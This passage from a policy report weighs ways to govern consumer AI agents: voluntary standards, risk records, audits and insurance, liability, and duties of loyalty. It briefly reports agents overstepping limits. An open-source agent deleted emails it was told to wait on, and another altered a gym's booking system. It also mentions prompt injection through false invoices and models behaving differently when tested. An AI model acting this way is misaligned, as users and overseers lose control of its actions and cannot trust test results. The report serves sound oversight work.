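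## Proposals for common rules and wider protection

The proposals for closing these gaps differ mainly in who would have to act. The table lists five and shows which links from instruction to action each could cover if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Who would act | Links it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry standards | Developers and the foundations that host their protocols | Tool call and authority, plus anything else the participants control |
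| A machine-readable record of risks | Developers, at the request of large buyers | Reading outside material and record, by reporting test results and contacts |
| Audits and insurance | Auditors, insurers and the vendors that hire them | Reading outside material, tool call and authority, through tests; redress, for whoever the policy covers |
| Legal duties | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Record, stopping and redress; authority and the receiving service, if the law requires permissions a bank can verify |
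| Default protection and a duty of loyalty | Harness makers, or lawmakers if they refuse | Instruction, planning, authority, and record with stopping |

### Voluntary standards led by industry

On January 8, 2026, NIST published a request for advice on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026) and said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines (NIST, 2026). Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive replies in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Trade associations also wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. The review's partial list of respondents consists mostly of companies and their associations and includes no consumer group.

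Anthropic argued in its reply that industry-led standards spread fastest. Companies adopted MCP within months, and Anthropic doubts that any formal standards process could match that speed. Open protocols also prevent one company from controlling the connections that every agent needs. Anthropic proposes that government staff join bodies such as the Agentic AI Foundation as observers or advisers, and that NIST provide agreed terms, realistic tests and a place to share incident data, which individual companies can't supply.

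Anthropic created MCP, so it has a stake in this arrangement. MCP's spread is good evidence that rivals can agree quickly on how to connect agents, but weaker evidence that they can agree on guardrails, since MCP still only recommends asking the user before a sensitive action. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that if common formats make agents very easy to connect, adoption could grow faster than the infrastructure that keeps them safe. They are describing a future network of agents with general intelligence, but the thousands of MCP servers that Zhou and Zhang found without authentication suggest that a modest version of the problem already exists.

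Anthropic expects the market to reward security because large enterprises demand guarantees before they adopt agents. It also acknowledges that the incentives around tools for agents currently favour "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true if only large buyers can demand security, in which case individual users would get whatever protection vendors extend to everyone.

The best reply is that voluntary standards can be updated quickly when gaps are found. In March, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that its definition of an incident did not fit an agent that does harm with access it legitimately has. In October, the US agencies defined the "SI control incident", which addresses much of that gap. The filings may not have caused this, but seven months is quick. There is also some agreement on what the standards should require. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and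 CrowdStrike all called for at least one deterministic limit outside the model, and a payment cap would be one.

Wallsten and Lam doubt that a NIST standard would stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to include it in their conditions. This partly answers the complaint that nobody enforces voluntary standards. It also makes the shortage of consumer groups in the consultation more serious, because the respondents may be helping to write rules that end up binding.

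### A shared record of an AI system's risks

In a position paper, Wasi and colleagues argue that every AI system should carry a structured, machine-readable file. Each country would keep its own laws and limits on acceptable risk, but developers would report the evidence in a common format. A small developer could then prepare one file instead of a different set of documents for each regulator.

Wasi and colleagues give a full example for a system that helps recruiters sort job applications. The right-hand column below applies the same headings to the woman's payment agent. This illustration is not from their paper.

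| Part of the record | Recruitment system | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version 2.3.1 and a digital fingerprint of the model | Versions of the model and harness, and the tools connected to them |
| Intended use | Sorting applications; no hiring decision without human review | Paying household bills; no first payment to an account without confirmation |
| Legal risk class | High-risk under the EU AI Act | Outside the Act's list of high-risk uses |
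| Data | Job adverts and past applications; too few candidates with non-traditional education | Which mailboxes and files the agent reads, and who receives the contents |
| Security test | Prompt injection pass rate of 0.93 | Success rate of false invoices, with the number of tries and whether attackers adapted |
| Fairness | A gap of 0.04 between genders, against a limit of 0.05 | Of little use for paying bills |
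| Monitoring | Alerts within 24 hours; automatic ranking switches off if there is a problem | How to halt payments and where to complain |
| Proof | A digital signature, and fingerprints of an internal and an outside audit | The same |

The security row gives a pass rate of 0.93, which presumably means that the system resisted 93 per cent of the injected instructions. The example identifies the applications used to test accuracy, but not the attacks used to test security. Defences that withstand fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones, so two developers could report 0.93 after tests of very different difficulty.

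Wasi and colleagues note that the signature proves nobody changed the figure after signing, but not that the test was fair. They would let independent auditors repeat the tests on the same data, make spot checks on the live system, and withdraw a certificate if incidents no longer match the certified results. They would also require developers to explain why they chose each measure, to discourage tuning a system to pass. They concede that methods for testing prompt injection are still immature and want governments to fund better ones.

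They expect purchasing requirements to spread the record without a treaty. Large public buyers would start to require it within one or two years, and the main cloud companies would settle on a single format after about three. Free software would cut the cost of producing a record to nearly zero. Formal approval by ISO might follow after four or five years. Their plan adds an extension for agents in the last of six stages, so the people with payment agents would wait longest. Even then, the record would describe a product and not a payment, so the woman's bank could learn from it how the agent performed in tests, but not that she had set a limit of $300.

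*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, proposes a mandatory "AI bill of materials" for each system. It would list the system's models, harness software, tools and outside agents, with their versions and known weaknesses. If researchers found a flaw in a popular MCP server, anyone could look up which products used it. A vendor's list would still miss tools that users add themselves.

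### Audits and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also deals in insurance. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes tests of the product itself. According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard, AIUC tests an agent in thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter. The auditor separately collects evidence about the company's controls.

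In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, compares this with earlier technologies. He points out that Benjamin Franklin started a fire insurance company in response to house fires, that the insurance industry gave rise to laboratories that test electrical appliances, and that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to find out which precautions work.

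Insurance discounts could encourage firms to adopt guardrails. Suppose Harris Plumbing's billing agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of sending customers a thief's account number, at a cost of $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, and an insurer would charge that plus its expenses. If a step to confirm changed account numbers halves the risk, the insurer can take up to $500 off the premium. The firm then has a reason to buy any such guardrail that costs less than the discount, even if nobody there understands prompt injection. A shared standard lets the insurer check for the guardrail without inspecting every customer itself.

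The market for insuring and certifying AI agents is growing. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy can cover an agent that gives a customer false information. In August, the software-building service Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to get the certificate, which came with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). The American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in October to offer a certification of business risk from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Gaps in older insurance policies may also create demand. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden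 AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers did not write conventional policies with agents in mind and that disputes may already be forming.

The 2 per cent is the hard part of the calculation. Insurers normally learn from years of claims how many attacks occur and what each one costs. AIUC presents its simulations as the risk profile insurers need, but simulations leave out both.

Losses from agents may also come all at once. If 10,000 insured firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and rarely more than 130. If all the firms use the same model and one flaw affects every agent, the insurer might see no claims for 99 years and 10,000 in the next. The average is the same, but reserves for 130 claims would fall far short in that year. Mallah raises the same concern about agents that share a model, and the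 AI Agent Index found that most products run on only a few model families. Insurers can limit this risk by capping their total exposure to each model, although that also limits how much cover they can sell.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and earns money from the insurance that follows. The vendor picks and pays its own auditor. Both arrangements encourage leniency. An insurer that has to pay claims has a reason to be strict, so lenient certificates are least likely when whoever runs the tests also bears part of the losses.

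Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause fewer incidents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that Sanmi Koyejo says the field is too young for a controlled comparison. Koyejo leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI that contributed to an AIUC-1 briefing. He expects specific technical controls to work better than general policies, as two-factor authentication did in ordinary security. He says early adopters report faster sales to businesses and easier audits. These commercial benefits aren't evidence that certified agents are safer.

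The certificate is aimed at businesses too. The British standards body BSI audits companies for it, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises it as a way to win "enterprise trust". The woman has no insurance policy of her own, but she would benefit if her harness maker improved its product to pass the audit, or if the maker's policy paid customers for their losses.

### Legal duties and liability

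Mallah thinks clear liability is the most effective way to get companies to adopt guardrails. He thinks much of this needs no new law, because regulators could confirm that existing rules on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud apply when an agent causes harm, and that the people and companies behind the agent are responsible. He supports an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and prevent companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid liability. The difference between American and British banks in Anderson's account of cash machine fraud is some evidence that liability changes behaviour, though cash machines are much simpler than AI agents.

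Fault is harder to establish with agents. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. No attacker is involved and nothing malfunctions. A court could blame the user's wording or the harness maker's failure to ask before a large deletion. A rule that made the developer pay in every such case would encourage confirmation steps but might also lead developers to block useful actions, as Anthropic already does with payments in its Chrome extension.

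Disclosure is the mildest legal duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues support it but consider it insufficient, because it helps only consumers who have the time and skill to judge what they read and an alternative to switch to. A user may also be unable to see which options an agent rejected. Private lawsuits have similar limits, since many harms are invisible to the user and too small to justify hiring a lawyer, such as a loss of $240.

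They therefore want Congress to make companies report harmful incidents with consumer agents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Reports would cover unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions, with shorter deadlines for worse cases. Mallah also wants reporting to be mandatory above a certain scale, because companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet. Both proposals are limited because a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic was slow to find its own. It is also not obvious who would report incidents with open-source agents that users run themselves, such as OpenClaw. In February a security researcher at Meta said that OpenClaw had deleted emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval.

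The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its 2024 cases against AI companies mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC could extend its power over unfair practices to agents that work against their users, but the agency has not settled which conduct would count as unfair.

On June 29, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the first federal law aimed at AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press. Under his AI AGENT Act, providers of agents would register with the FTC, which would list those that meet basic privacy and security standards. NIST would develop a system of permissions that expire and that users can revoke. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft doesn't require registered providers to use NIST's system, and suggest making its use a condition of registration.

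With that change, the bill would address a gap that no voluntary proposal has closed. The woman's bank could check who the customer is, which company runs the agent and what the customer allowed. It could then refuse anything the customer had not allowed. The bank would still have to connect its systems to the scheme, and the bill is still a discussion draft.

### Protection by default and a duty of loyalty

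Several proposals would protect people who never open a settings page. Mallah wants an agent's permissions to expire unless the user renews them. He also wants one simple screen where users can stop any agent, cancel all its credentials and read everything it did, including the steps between their request and the result. He says consumer products lack such logs because developers have not implemented them, not because of any technical barrier. Enterprise customers can get full session records, which supports his claim.

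He also proposes that agents prefer reversible actions and delay outgoing ones. An agent could, for example, schedule the plumber's payment for the next morning and notify the woman that evening. She could then cancel the transfer even if she had approved it carelessly, and legitimate payments would arrive only a day late.

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager 1Password, told Help Net Security that sandboxes, short-lived credentials and full logs should be part of every agent platform and "should not require custom engineering". She was talking about companies without AI security specialists, but her argument applies even more to households. It also suggests that vendors should build in the free sandboxes and filters that individuals struggle to configure. Anthropic, despite its doubts about detailed rules, asks NIST to describe what "secure by default" means for tools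 and what users should be able to expect before they connect an agent.

#### Certification for consumers

A public mark could help people choose between products they can't test. BBB National Programs' *Comments in Response to RFI* proposes independent reviews of agents, with trust marks, regular reassessment, and procedures for complaints and disputes. BBB National Programs is an American non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, so it could provide the service it recommends. The proposed procedures would still give the woman a way to complain, which AIUC-1 and the risk record do not, if her harness maker joined the scheme.

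Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for the public, has written *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, which requires AI products for personal finance to put the customer's financial interests first. It also includes a "duty of vigor" to tell people about rights and options they may not know they have. The standard argues that developers can already build such duties into an agent and that the obstacle is what companies choose to maximise. That is plausible for rules about commissions or the use of data, but less convincing for prompt injection, which developers still do not always prevent despite having every reason to.

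People could then choose agents partly by how well they serve their users. According to Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, the organization and the GliaNet Alliance, which promotes a pledge to act in users' interests, have discussed how to create this market pressure. It would work only if the signals were reliable and ordinary buyers saw them.

#### What loyalty would require

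Genasci Smith and colleagues would go beyond voluntary marks and make developers and deployers fiduciaries, a legal status that obliges lawyers, for example, to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The duty would fall on the companies, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would have at least four parts:

- disclose business relationships that could influence the agent's choices;
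- do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that seriously harm their interests;
- use data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
- get the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

Suppose the woman asks her agent to find a plumber, and the harness maker earns a fee whenever the agent recommends a particular firm. The harness maker would have to tell her about the fee, and could not steer her towards a much worse deal to earn it. If the fee were not disclosed, she might never suspect a problem, since the agent would have done what she asked.

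The case for the duty rests more on incentives than on documented harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Amazon's shopping agents, which could favour Amazon's advertisers, but they do not show that the agents have done so. The evidence about who bears the risk is firmer. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* finds that the terms of consumer AI products put the risk on users through disclaimers and caps on liability, and that paying for a "Plus" or "Pro" plan generally does not change this. Providers of professional software, especially for lawyers, often accept more responsibility, so the consumer terms look like a commercial choice.

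Loyal Agents defines loyalty as behaviour that testers can measure against an explicit contract between the user, the provider and the agent. This definition responds to the possible objection that a user's "best interests" are too vague for a developer to build into an agent or a court to enforce. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and only within the task she gave it. It would begin in sectors such as health care and finance that already have similar duties.

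The duty of loyalty would do less to address the false invoice. A harness maker can have no conflict of interest and still sell an agent that can be deceived by hidden text. The consent requirement might help, but only if the woman was told that the account was new when she was asked to approve the payment, and many people approve such requests without reading them. The duty would not protect outsiders either, because an agent can harm them while serving its user, as one did when it altered a gym's booking system to get its user into a class.

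### The case against a universal standard

The first argument against a single standard for all agents is that they differ too much. Anthropic lists chat assistants that run code, browser agents, coding agents and groups of agents that share a task, each with its own risks and relationship to the user. Tests also showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was far easier to attack when it operated a computer through its screen than when it worked in a restricted coding environment. A single pass mark for the model would have misled buyers about at least one of these settings.

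The differences between agents are a reason to vary the requirements by risk, as both Mallah and BBB National Programs propose. Mallah would consider how independently an agent acts, what it may do, how much harm it could cause and where it runs. An agent that only reads a company's documents would need far less testing than one that can make payments. The differences are a weaker argument against shared basic requirements, because expiring permissions, a stop control and a readable log make sense for almost any agent that acts on someone's accounts.

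Early rules can also lock in a poor design, even if they look sensible at the time. If a 2025 law had required agents to request approval before every action, it would have locked in a weak guardrail, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused few dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's filing, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. A rule based only on approvals would overlook those interruptions as a form of supervision. An early mandate might also have preserved MCP's sessions and opening handshake, which its maintainers have since removed.

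Delay also has drawbacks. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to smartphones, where apps could copy people's contacts and other data for several years before scandals and FTC action led Apple and Google to add proper permissions. By then, a trade in that data had developed. Early laws don't always last, either. Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act before the original law took effect, which spared companies from a rigid rule but left consumers without the original protections.

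To reduce the danger of standards freezing, Wasi and colleagues propose requiring results instead of methods and updating parts of a standard separately. They accept that frequent changes could exhaust the companies that must comply. Each required result also needs a reliable test, so the proposal works better for "the agent cannot pay more than $300" than for "the agent resists prompt injection".

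There is less evidence about the burden on small developers. In Wallsten and Lam's review, only ACT, a trade association for app makers, raised it directly, warning that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut small developers out. Wallsten and Lam agree that compliance costs weigh more on small firms, but do not think large ones are currently capturing the process, because the respondents come from many parts of the industry. They worry more about identity standards, where several companies are promoting their own designs. If NIST chose one, every competitor would have to build around it.

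Wasi and colleagues reply that incompatible rules already burden small firms, but neither side has measured the costs for developers of agents. Those costs probably depend on what a standard requires. Using a free tool to generate a risk record would cost a five-person company little, while quarterly tests with thousands of attacks could cost it a lot.

The danger of false assurance has the most evidence behind it. Mallah warns that certifying agents one at a time creates a false sense of security, because agents can cause harm together that none would cause alone. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, linked CaMeL agents leaked data. Target had a payment-card certificate and was still breached. Mallah adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which could make even an honest result misleading.

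A label can also go out of date when a vendor changes a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, and AIUC's quarterly tests could miss such a change for up to three months. Printing the version, settings, date and type of attack on the certificate would help a company's security staff, but the woman is more likely to look only at the badge. For her, a narrow promise that a bank or harness can enforce, such as a cap on payments to new accounts, would be safer than a general claim that the agent is secure.
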